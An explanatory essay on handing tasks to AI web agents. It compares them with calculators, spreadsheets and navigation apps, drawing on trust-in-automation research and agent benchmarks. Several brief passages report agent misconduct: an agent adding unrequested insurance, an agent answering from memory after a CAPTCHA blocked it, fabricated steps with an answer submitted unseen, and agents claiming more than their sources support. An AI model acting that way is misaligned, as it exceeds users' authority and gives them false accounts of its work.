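# Delegating tasks to AI tools: how much trust and control to hand over

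## What it means to hand a task to a tool

Delegating a task means handing it to someone or something else, along with some discretion over how to do it. People have long delegated sums to calculators and route-finding to navigation apps. They can now also tell an AI agent, "Book me a train to Leeds on Friday for under £60." An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, step by step, towards a goal the user has set. A web agent is an AI agent that acts on websites and online accounts, often through the user's own browser, and its provider is the company that runs it.

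In late 2026, shopping has made delegation a question for consumers. *Should you trust new AI agents with your money and data?* (Bisaha and Ruwitch, 2026) describes technology companies that want agents to become the new way to shop, but buyers are warier. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which people seemed comfortable taking advice from AI, but most were not ready to give an agent control of their money. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more* (Hale, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which roughly one consumer in ten would already let an agent complete a purchase without asking.

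The Leeds request hands over the work of opening the rail site, entering the date, comparing fares and typing in a name. It also hands over discretion, because the user has not said which station to leave from, whether a 5.40 departure will do, whether the ticket may be non-refundable or whether the £60 has to cover the trip home. The agent will settle whatever the user leaves open. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) treats this as unavoidable because people delegate in short, under-specified sentences. The agent therefore has to interpret the task, choose the actions and decide how to report on them, and at each step it can finish the job in a way the user did not want.

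The user also gives the agent authority to act in their name. When the agent presses the payment button, the rail company sells the user a ticket, and the user's bank pays for it. The scope of the task is the set of actions the user has authorised. An agent that finds a £54 fare and adds £5 of travel insurance has stayed under the budget but gone outside the scope, which is overreach even if the insurance turns out to be useful.

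A user who hands over work can give the tool different amounts of discretion and authority. Asking only for a list of Friday trains under £60 gives it a good deal of discretion but no authority to buy. If the user instead specifies the 9.15, the fare and the card to use, the tool has authority to buy the ticket but hardly any discretion.

Authority also comes in degrees. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for granting permissions to agents, distinguishes full delegation, in which the agent acts for the user without constraints, from scoped delegation, which covers only some of the user's permitted actions or resources, and conditional delegation, which applies only when a stated condition is met. The Leeds request is scoped because it covers one ticket, and conditional because it applies only if the ticket costs less than £60. But the software may have far more access than the request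 requires. If the agent works in a browser already logged in to the rail account, it can probably also cancel next month's trip, and the wording of the request doesn't prevent that.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, adds responsibility and accountability to the list of what a delegator transfers. That makes sense when a person or a firm takes on the job. But a web agent has no money to compensate the user if it books the wrong ticket, so some person or company has to be accountable for its bookings, and the user would do well to know which one before paying.

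### How a web agent works

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the common pattern for a web agent as a loop. The agent observes the current page, chooses an action, applies it to the live page and repeats these steps with the changed page. Agents observe the page through screenshots, a text version of its structure, or both. The loop ends when the agent has completed the task, cannot make progress or decides to stop.

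Google's developer documentation describes a version with a safety check in the middle. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a suggested action, such as a click at particular coordinates, and newer models add a short statement of what the click is for. A safety system may label the action as allowed, as needing the user's confirmation or as blocked. Unless the action is blocked or awaiting confirmation, the program carries it out and sends the model a new screenshot. A companion page, Google's *Computer Use model and tool*, adds that an error, a safety filter or the user can also end the loop. For the Leeds ticket, this might take a couple of dozen turns: click the destination box, type "Leeds", pick Friday from the calendar, scroll, and continue to the payment button. There a cautious design shows an approval prompt, a request that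 the user allow or refuse that one action before it runs.

A web agent's model acts on the browser through a harness, the code that carries the model's decisions to the page and the page's reactions back. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a contest for finding answers on live websites, and traces many of its failures to the harness. In early runs, every click landed at three-quarters of its intended coordinates. The service that ran the model was shrinking each screenshot before the model saw it, so the model gave correct positions for the smaller image and the harness applied them to the full-size page. On one real page, clicks landed 122 to 189 pixels off target before the repair and within 5 pixels after it. Success on a set of 24 practice tasks rose from 8 to 20, although the repaired version also contained other changes. In another case, the harness reported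 no detectable change after a click that had worked, so the model gave up on it. This agent only looked things up, but on a booking page a click 150 pixels off target can select Saturday instead of Friday, and an agent that receives a false report of a failed payment may pay again.

Han used the same model in all four contest entries, but the score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100. Some of that rise may be chance variation on live sites. Still, knowing which model a tool uses helps less in judging its reliability than one might think.

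### Trust, reliance and control

People use "trust" to mean several things that should be distinguished. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude of expecting a person or machine to help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of actually leaving work to the tool. Control is the power to limit what the tool does, stop it and reverse what it has done.

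Trust influences how much people rely on a tool but does not fully determine it. Lee and See point to operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. A traveller may think highly of an agent and still buy the Leeds ticket by hand, because that takes two minutes and connecting the rail account takes ten. People can also keep relying on a tool after they stop trusting it. If an employer books all travel through one agent, the staff may go on using it after it has got two dates wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The managers' presence changed how much the operators relied on the machinery, but presumably not their opinion of it.

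Control can also change while trust and reliance stay the same. A user who gives the agent a prepaid card with £60 on it gains control, but thinks no better of the agent and uses it just as often. If a provider's update removes the confirmation step, the user loses control, and one who doesn't read release notes will go on trusting and relying on the agent as before. The second case is more worrying because the user's trust rests on a safeguard that no longer exists.

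Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Suppose an agent books the right train 19 times in 20. A user with calibrated trust expects about one wrong booking in 20. Whether to rely on the agent then depends on how much a wrong booking would matter, which is little if the ticket is refundable and a lot if it is the last train before a job interview. Trust can also be too coarse. The same agent may read timetables almost perfectly and handle railcard discounts badly, so a single overall level of trust would be wrong about both. Lee and See use the term specificity for how well trust distinguishes between parts of a system like these. They use resolution for how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is poor when a tool goes from hopeless to excellent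 and the user's trust barely changes.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as relying on it too little. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

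Disuse is often a reasonable response to a bad design. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause it, and that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a warning catches every bad booking and wrongly flags one good booking in 20. If one booking in 200 is bad, 200 bookings produce one true warning and about ten false ones, so most users would learn to dismiss the warnings.

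Automation bias, by contrast, makes misuse more likely. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A user may act on wrong output. For example, the agent reports a ticket for Friday the 11th, and the user passes that date on to a friend although an unread email from the rail company gives the 12th. A user may also miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when the agent's summary leaves out engineering works on the line and the user doesn't think to check.

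### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people are bad at watching an automated system and stepping in when something goes wrong. Supervising an AI agent, which seems the obvious remedy, requires the user to do both. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator mostly to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Citing vigilance studies from as early as 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

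Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use and the operator has to step in when the process is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. The better the automation, the less practice the operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also argued that when a computer decides faster than a person and uses more criteria, nobody can verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

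Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks, where trained staff work long shifts. Booking a train takes a few minutes, so the half-hour limit hardly matters for a single task. But Bainbridge also observed that people stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and that probably does carry over. After forty good bookings, a user is likely to approve the forty-first without reading it. This problem affects every level of supervision, from approving each click to reading a report at the end.

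Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but web agents often do not. Han's agent failed in two ways that would have looked like finished work to a user. When a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) stopped an early version, the agent answered from the model's memory instead. On another task, the model made up a whole sequence of steps in one reply and submitted an answer without having seen the data.

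Mittal and colleagues found something similar when they studied users. They identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, then questioned 73 experienced users about them. The failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Participants were rating described scenarios, so their answers show what they expect to miss, which may differ from what they do miss. Those who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, which is consistent with Bainbridge's view that people learn about faults by dealing with them.

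### Consent, purpose and control

Calibrated trust concerns whether the tool will do the job, but whether it is allowed to, and on what terms, depends on consent, purpose and control.

Checking consent means finding out who has agreed to what. The user must have authorised the action, but is rarely the only person involved. An agent booking train tickets uses the rail company's website and, if the booking is for two, enters a friend's name and perhaps date of birth. The company and the friend are third parties, meaning people or organisations affected by the action who are neither the user nor the provider. The user's agreement does not imply theirs. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers differ in how much they let shopping agents do on their sites, and that Amazon blocks outside agents.

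Considering purpose means asking what the access is for and whether each use serves that purpose. An agent that checks a calendar to see whether Friday is free before making a booking is using the access as the user intended. If the provider keeps the calendar data and uses it the next month to advertise hotels, that is a purpose the user never had in mind, even though the user clicked "allow" for calendar access.

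Control is the user's ability to set limits before the task starts, stop it while it runs and reverse it afterwards. Whether a task can be reversed depends heavily on the action. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which anyone can undo, with sending one, executing a financial trade or deleting a database, and they want stricter limits on authority for irreversible actions. In the documentation for its own tool, which is still a preview release, Google goes further by recommending close supervision for important tasks and advising against using the tool at all for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where serious errors cannot be corrected. Buying the wrong £60 train ticket may not count as a serious error, but buying the wrong non-refundable flights for a family of four probably does, even though an agent buys both in much the same way.

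## What happened with calculators, spreadsheets and navigation apps

Researchers have had decades to study how calculators, spreadsheets and navigation apps affect their users. Most have asked whether users lose the ability to do the work themselves, or whether they notice when a result is wrong. Studies of calculators provide good evidence on both questions. Research on spreadsheets has dealt almost entirely with errors, and research on navigation apps mostly with lost skill.

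### Calculators in schools

A pupil who types 6,766 ÷ 12 into a calculator hands over the long division, but still has to decide that division is the right operation, enter the numbers correctly and judge whether the answer makes sense. The pupil makes fewer slips and has more time for harder problems. Critics worried that pupils who never did long division would not develop the feel for numbers they need to judge the answer.

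In the United States, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics' *Calculators in the Classroom* (1979) encouraged calculators but held that pupils would still need to learn computation. The council's *Agenda for Action* (1980) called on schools to take full advantage of calculators at all grade levels. In a 1987 Los Angeles Times article, *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, the textbook publisher John Saxon objected that some children who got a calculator too early would treat it as "a magic box" and resist the drudgery that builds number sense. He accepted calculators in high school, so the disagreement was largely about age.

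The dispute over calculators in schools lasted for decades. Education Week (1988) reported that the heads of the US state school systems were split, but eventually backed the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) while adding that calculators should not make computational skills less important. *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (Cavanagh, 2005) reports that the council, still facing criticism, issued a new statement in 2005 stressing "balance" between calculators and pencil and paper. In England, ministers banned calculators from the national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds starting in 2014. The minister responsible, Elizabeth Truss, wanted to reduce pupils' dependency on calculators "for the most basic sums" (Daily Excelsior, *Calculators 'a plus' for students after all*).

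Researchers had meanwhile run well over a hundred studies, typically comparing the test results of classes that used calculators in mathematics lessons with those of classes that did not. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 such studies, found gains in computation, especially where pupils could also use calculators in the test, but little sign that pupils understood the concepts better.

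The main evidence still comes from two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Hembree and Dessart covered 79 studies in 1986, and Ellington covered 54 more in 2003. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review for an English charity, the Education Endowment Foundation, sets their results side by side. The figures below are effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average scores of classes with and without calculators, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores spread. A positive figure means the calculator classes scored higher.

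| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculator in the test | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, calculator allowed in the test | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.41 lifts an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 66th, and an effect of −0.02 leaves the pupil's position almost unchanged. So most of the advantage in calculation depended on having the calculator at hand. Ellington's figures for calculation cover only computation, and a broader measure of operational skills gives 0.17 without a calculator in the test and 0.32 with one. A test that allows calculators measures the pupil and the tool together, which is a fair measure of what the pupil can get done. Only a test without calculators can reveal a loss of skill,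 and on average those tests showed no loss.

Younger children may be an exception. In Grade 4, when children are nine or ten, Hembree and Dessart found an effect of −0.15 in tests without calculators, based on only seven results. Hodgen and colleagues cite an analysis of international test data from 2007, in which Year 5 pupils did worse in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned calculators. Year 9 pupils did better in countries with free use than in those with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak support for Saxon's view about age.

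How teachers used calculators seems to have mattered more than whether they allowed them. In an English project called Calculator-Aware Number, primary schools taught mental methods explicitly and expected pupils to decide when to use a calculator. In a follow-up study, Ruthven found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent in it and used calculators less often than a comparison group. The schools changed their teaching and their calculator policy together, so these results can't be attributed to calculators alone.

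These studies show little about long-term loss of skill, because most of them tested pupils straight after the lessons. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), the dissertation behind the 2003 meta-analysis, found too little data for a significant result on whether skills lasted, and not enough to analyse whether they carried over to other subjects. The pupils were also still being taught arithmetic, so the studies don't cover adults who have not done a long division for twenty years.

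Hodgen and colleagues concluded that secondary pupils should have frequent access to calculators but that primary pupils should not use them every day. On the English ban, the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* compares calculators to dictionaries, which pupils should learn to use but generally don't take into a spelling test. That seems right, because a school can keep calculators out of the exam to measure unaided skill and still use them in lessons.

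### Calculators that gave wrong answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, programmed an on-screen calculator to give some wrong answers to test whether people would notice. They ran three experiments with 482 American undergraduates, who believed they were trying out a tutoring program. The researchers counted a student as suspicious of an answer if the student retyped the whole problem, or entered the right answer after seeing the wrong one.

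In the first experiment, half of the 240 students had a calculator that added 15% to the correct answer on two of the six problems. One problem asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The calculator displayed 60 instead of 52, and 20 of the 94 students who used it for this problem were suspicious (21%). The other problem asked for the cost per credit hour when 12 hours cost $6,766, which was harder to judge by eye. The calculator displayed 648 instead of 563.83, and only 8 of 109 users were suspicious (7%). When the researchers invited comments at the end, 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned doubts about it.

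An error of 15% is easy to miss, so the second experiment raised it to 120%, which put the grandmother's age at about 114. Of the 87 users, 53 (61%) were suspicious and the rest carried on. On the tuition problem, 15% were suspicious.

The researchers also added errors that broke a basic rule of arithmetic. When the calculator gave a negative answer to −9 × −7, 58% of users were suspicious. Only 26% were suspicious when it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, even though half of 0.9 must be less than 1.

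In all three experiments, students with higher numeracy scores were more likely to spot the errors. They were no less likely to use the calculator, so their advantage lay in judging its answers. The researchers also delayed the answer by four seconds, hoping students would make their own estimate, but the delay had no detectable effect.

Concrete wording made students much more likely to suspect an error, but only when the errors were large. Half the students saw the problems as everyday situations (a grandmother's age, a restaurant tip) and half saw bare numbers. With 15% errors, the wording had no measurable effect. With 120% errors, the everyday wording multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. When LaCour and colleagues compared the experiments, they found no significant rise in suspicion from the bigger errors alone. The rise came from students who had a situation to compare the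 answer with. Most people know that a grandmother is unlikely to be 114, but they have no particular reason to doubt 114 as the answer to "1,994 minus 1,942".

The third experiment offered $5 gift cards to twelve of the top 15% of performers. Scores on the numeracy questions were higher than in the earlier experiments, but overall suspicion did not rise significantly. Of 96 users, 53 (55%) doubted the grandmother's age. This result doesn't rule out that money helps, because the prizes came to about 50 cents per participant and nobody told the students that the prize depended on catching a faulty calculator.

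Some of the students' errors were unrelated to the faults the researchers had planted. When asked to simplify −5.25², only 7 of 120 students in the second experiment gave the correct negative answer. (By convention, the square applies only to 5.25, not to the minus sign.) About 18% mistakenly typed −5.25 × −5.25, which the calculator evaluated correctly, and accepted the positive result.

Trusting a calculator's arithmetic is sensible, because real calculators almost never get a sum wrong. But a user who presses a wrong key or chooses the wrong operation still gets a wrong answer, and the experiments suggest that many would accept it. The experiments may overstate the problem a little, since little was at stake and students could have had doubts without acting on them. They also can't show that calculators caused the poor checking. In Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple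 calculator errors* (2019), LaCour suggested that students now get less practice at working out simple problems by hand. That is plausible, but the experiments had no group of students who had grown up without calculators.

Students who had become suspicious of the calculator on one problem still used it on later problems about as often as everyone else, which suggests that losing trust in a tool may not reduce reliance on it.

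### Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet takes over recalculation. When an accountant changes one interest rate, the spreadsheet updates every figure that depends on it, which could take hours by hand. The user still writes the formulas, which are in effect small programs that often nobody tests.

Raymond Panko collected the research in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998, later revised) and found that close audits turned up errors in roughly nine out of ten working spreadsheets. People who built spreadsheets in laboratory experiments typically made mistakes in a few per cent of cells. In *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009), Powell, Baker and Lawson audited 50 spreadsheets that organisations were using and found a lower error rate of 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on what counts as an error.

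A 1% error rate is tolerable for a single formula, but a spreadsheet's final figure may depend on hundreds of them. If each formula has probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n formulas is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 formulas and 95% for 300. To reduce it to 5% in a sheet of 1,000 formulas, someone would have to make no more than about one mistake in 20,000. This method slightly overestimates the risk when one formula has been copied down a column, because the copies are right or wrong together. It is better to count only the formulas that someone wrote separately.

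Checking catches only some of the errors in a spreadsheet. In a 1999 experiment, Panko asked students to inspect a spreadsheet he had planted with errors. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. If a lone inspector removes 63% of the errors from the sheet of 300 formulas, the chance that at least one remains falls from 95% to about 67%. With a group, it falls to about 40%. People also tend to be overconfident in the spreadsheets they build. Brown and Gould (1987) had nine experienced users build three spreadsheets each. The users were quite confident in their work, but 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors.

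Powell, Baker and Lawson later estimated the effects of errors in 25 working spreadsheets. They found that many errors had no effect on any number, while others affected unimportant parts of the sheet. But some changed key results substantially, and a few errors of that kind have become famous.

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which reported that the economies of countries with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper in arguments for cutting spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained the working spreadsheet and saw that an averaging formula stopped five rows too early, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) put the corrected average at 2.2% growth. The missing rows explain only about 0.3 percentage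 points of the difference. The rest came from Reinhart and Rogoff's choices about which years to include and how to weight countries. They admitted the spreadsheet error but defended those choices. The error went unnoticed for three years, and Herndon found it only because they shared the file.

In January 2012, JPMorgan introduced a risk model for a large portfolio of credit derivatives. According to the bank's own task force, the model ran on a series of spreadsheets that staff filled by copying and pasting. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. The result was half what it should have been, so the portfolio looked less volatile than it was. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio that year. The traders' positions caused the loss, but the model made those positions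 look safer while they were growing.

In the autumn of 2020, Public Health England lost track of 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests for up to a week. The agency was loading laboratory results into an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and the software left out whatever did not fit. People who tested positive got their results, but contact tracers did not get their names in time to warn their contacts. Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared areas with more and fewer lost cases and estimated that the delay led to more than 100,000 additional infections.

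The economists and the bank's modeller wrote faulty formulas, and the software carried them out as written. Excel can also change what a user enters. For example, it reads SEPT2, formerly the name of a human gene, as the second of September. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) found such errors in about a fifth of the genetics papers that came with Excel gene lists. In 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed the ones that Excel kept converting. Few of the scientists can have known that they had delegated the interpretation of their data to Excel, which is probably why so many missed the change.

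### Navigation apps and the ability to find the way

A driver who follows turn-by-turn directions hands over both the choice of route and the work of keeping track of where they are. In return, the driver gets to unfamiliar places more easily and learns about traffic jams that no mental map could include. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, found that people most often reported using such live information on time and traffic, and that they adjusted their use to how well they knew an area. (GPS, the satellite positioning system, is the usual shorthand for these apps in the research.)

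*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies of how navigation apps affect their users and pooled the results of 18. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. GPS use had a correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of the surroundings, measured by tasks such as pointing to a landmark or drawing a map, and −0.25 with people's ratings of their own sense of direction. Its correlation with success in finding the way was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.41, so the relationship could be moderately positive or moderately negative.

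Those correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 3% for knowledge of the surroundings and 6% for sense of direction. Miola and colleagues also rated 16 of the 23 studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

The navigation experiments provide little evidence about whether people can still find their way without an app. Eight of the nine tested people while they were using the app, which is like letting pupils keep their calculators in a test. In six of those eight, app users did better than people with a map, a compass or some other aid. Only one experiment tested people before and after they used the app, and it found no difference.

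Results on people's knowledge of their surroundings depended on the type of study. Six experiments assigned people to learn an area with GPS or by some other means. GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. The five studies that only measured how much people used or looked at GPS all found that heavier users knew less. The negative average therefore depends heavily on studies that can't separate cause from effect.

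Topete and colleagues set out two explanations for such correlations. People who rely on GPS may get less practice and lose the skill, or people who find navigation difficult and stressful may choose to use GPS more. The two can also reinforce each other, when a poor navigator relies on the app and so gets even less practice. A study that measures everyone once will find the same negative correlation in each case. A third factor could also produce it, such as having just moved to a city, since newcomers probably use the app more and know the streets less.

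*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) followed people over time to test the direction of cause and effect between GPS use and spatial memory. Fifty regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, navigated virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. In one maze, they learned which paths led to hidden objects, then saw the same paths in new pairs. Someone who had memorised "go left at the pyramids" would now go wrong, while someone who knew where the path lay among the landmarks would not. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on several measures, with correlations of around −0.2.

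About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second round of re-paired paths (a correlation of −0.68) and in drawing a map of the other maze (−0.52). Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline. They reason that if poor navigators had turned to GPS, heavy users would have rated their sense of direction lower, which they did not.

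Following people over time gives better evidence than measuring them once, but this follow-up is too weak to support so firm a conclusion. It was unplanned and covered 13 people, and only 3 of its 11 maze measures had a reliable link to hours of use. The argument about cause is weaker still, because it relies on people's ratings of their own sense of direction to measure their ability. In this study, people who rated themselves higher did somewhat worse on the re-paired paths. The test of whether the heavier users' self-ratings had fallen over the three years gave a confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which rules out almost nothing.

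A much larger study of older people did not find the same pattern. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed and tested 895 drivers aged 65 and over, of whom 82% used GPS. More frequent users rated their own orientation worse but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. People who kept GPS on as a backup in case they forgot the route did score lower than non-users on one memory test. Weaker memory may have led them to use GPS this way, since people who forget routes have good reason to want a backup.

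Morrissey and colleagues also found a likely benefit. GPS users drove about 6,900 miles in a typical year, compared with 5,500 for non-users. Among drivers with poorer wayfinding ability, GPS users also drove more. For someone who would otherwise give up unfamiliar journeys, the extra travel could matter far more than a slightly worse mental map. But as with the harm, the direction of cause is unclear, because people who drive a lot have more use for directions. To settle either question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use GPS or go without it for months, then test them unaided. None of the 23 studies that Miola and colleagues reviewed did this.

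### Accidents and side streets

Navigation errors sometimes cause physical harm. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, collected news reports of 158 serious incidents in which people were following a navigation device, including crashes and cars stranded in remote places. One recurring cause was missing information about the road, such as whether it was paved or how much clearance a bridge left. An app that lacks a bridge's height will give the driver of a tall lorry the same directions as a car driver, with no warning. The lorry driver can see the bridge, but has only seconds to notice the danger, doubt the directions and act.

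News reports don't show how common such accidents are, because reporters write about a car that ends up in a lake but not about the millions of uneventful journeys, or the drivers who would have got lost or crashed using a paper map. The catalogue shows how things go wrong, but not whether navigation apps make driving more or less dangerous overall.

Navigation apps can also harm people who don't use them, because a driver who asks for the fastest route lets the app determine whose street it runs through. If an app sends 200 drivers an hour down a residential street to save them two minutes each, the people who live there get a car every 18 seconds. In January 2018 the borough of Leonia in New Jersey, near a busy bridge into New York, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. The apps had worked as intended, and no driver had done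 anything unusual. A court later struck down the ordinance.

### What the tools share and where they differ

With all three tools, most of the errors that went uncaught began outside the part of the work that the tool does well. The student chose the wrong operation, the economists' formula stopped five rows short, and the map lacked the height of the bridge. Calculators and spreadsheets rarely make arithmetic mistakes, and navigation apps are very good at finding a fast route on the map they have, so users had good reason to trust the computation. But they extended that trust to the whole result, which is the lack of specificity that Lee and See described.

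Users noticed errors when they had some expectation to compare with the result. The students had one for the grandmother's age but not for the cost of a credit hour. Losing skill therefore matters even to people who never intend to work without the tool, because someone with no feel for numbers or no idea which way is north has less to check the tool against. The evidence that such a loss happens is uneven, though. Classroom comparisons found none on average for calculators, and research on navigation hasn't yet established whether people lost the skill or lacked it to begin with.

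These tools differ widely in how quickly people notice an error. A driver whose navigation app picks the wrong road will usually find out before the journey ends. Someone who doubts a calculator can repeat the sum in seconds. But a wrong formula in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years if its result looks plausible, and most people who rely on that result will never see the file.

The tools also leave different amounts to their users' judgement. A calculator makes no decisions for the user and a spreadsheet makes very few, although one unnoticed default, which converts gene names to dates, put errors into published genetics papers. A navigation app chooses a route by criteria its maker has set, and the driver seldom sees the reasons for the choice. This discretion makes the app useful in an unfamiliar city, but it also allowed apps to route commuter traffic through Leonia.

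## How a web task handed to a model differs

Calculators, spreadsheets and navigation apps mostly give the user a result, and the user decides what to do with it. A web agent can also act on the result. For example, it can choose a hotel and pay for a room, and the hotel will treat the booking as the user's.

### One trip, four tools

Suppose two friends in London are planning a weekend in Ghent on a budget of £600. Their hotel costs €276 for two nights, and a pound buys €1.15. One of them types 276 ÷ 1.15 into a calculator and gets £240. Pressing × by mistake would give £317.40, which is wrong but plausible, like the tuition fee that nearly all the students in the calculator experiments accepted. The mistake does harm only if the friends act on it, perhaps by turning down a hotel they could afford.

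They then enter £240 for the hotel, £190 for trains and £120 for food in a spreadsheet, a total of £550. If the sum stops one row short and leaves out the food, the sheet shows £430. The friends will think they have £170 left when they have £50, but they will go over budget only if they then spend too much themselves.

Some travellers let a navigation app pick their walking route from Ghent station to their hotel. If it takes them to another hotel with a similar name, they lose half an hour and walk back.

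For the booking, one of the friends tells a web agent, "Book the hotel and the trains for the two of us, under £450." While the agent searches and lists options, it only gives the user information, as the other tools do. Then it picks a non-refundable rate because that is cheaper, enters both names, ticks the box that accepts the hotel's terms and pays. The hotel can now keep the money even if neither friend wanted that rate.

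The agent starts committing the user when it sends something that another party can act on or hold the user to. That usually happens at the "confirm" button, but it can happen earlier. For example, the agent might email a hotel on the user's behalf to ask for a late arrival, or give a rail company a friend's date of birth. Both actions have consequences even if no one pays, so a user who watches only for the payment would miss them.

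| | Calculator | Spreadsheet | Navigation app | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Arithmetic | Recalculation, some automatic conversion | Choosing and updating a route | Most things the user could do in the browser |
| Same input, same output? | Yes | Nearly always | Not when traffic or the map changes | Often not, because the pages and the model's choices both vary |
| How exact the request is | Exact | Exact formulas | Exact destination, loose criteria | An ordinary sentence with gaps |
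| Who can alter what it reads | The user | Anyone who can edit the file or its data | The map company and its data suppliers | Any site, seller, advertiser or reviewer on the pages it visits |
| Whose identity it acts under | Nobody's | Usually nobody's | Nobody's, since the user does the travelling | The user's |
| Who else is affected | Nobody directly | People who rely on the figures | Other road users and residents | Sellers, companions, anyone it contacts |
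| How an error shows | As an odd number, if the user has an estimate | Often not at all | Usually on the way | Sometimes as a finished task |
| Can the user undo it? | Yes, by retyping | Yes, but not decisions already based on it | Usually, by turning back | Only if the action and the other party allow it |

### How many tasks web agents complete

In September 2026, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* described how Decodo, which sells web-data services, compared 45 agents. No agent scored the full 20 points, and scores were lowest for transactions, averaging 0.43 out of 2. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) explains that Decodo first scored how clearly each vendor documented ten functions, then tested selected claims, so the average isn't a success rate. An agent whose vendor never mentioned purchases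 presumably scored badly even if it could make them. The comparison is more useful on safeguards. Only two products, Amazon Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop, documented both completing a purchase and pausing for the user's confirmation first.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them, measure completion more directly. In November, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 300 tasks on 20 websites that the researchers host, including a flight search and a lodging site. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 62.3%. That score may underestimate how well an agent would book the trip, because more than a quarter of the tasks require listening to audio or watching video, which booking a hotel does not. But it may also be an overestimate, because no real shop was trying to keep the agents out and some requests were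 unusually precise, such as one for the fastest flight from New York to Los Angeles that specified which to choose if several tied.

Results from the live web are lower. *EverydayBench* (2026), also from November, has 77 tasks, and the best of 23 combinations of model and software passed 42 of them (55%). The stronger agents most often lost points for claiming more than the page they cited supported. On the Ghent trip, an agent might report "free cancellation" when the hotel's page offers it only until Thursday.

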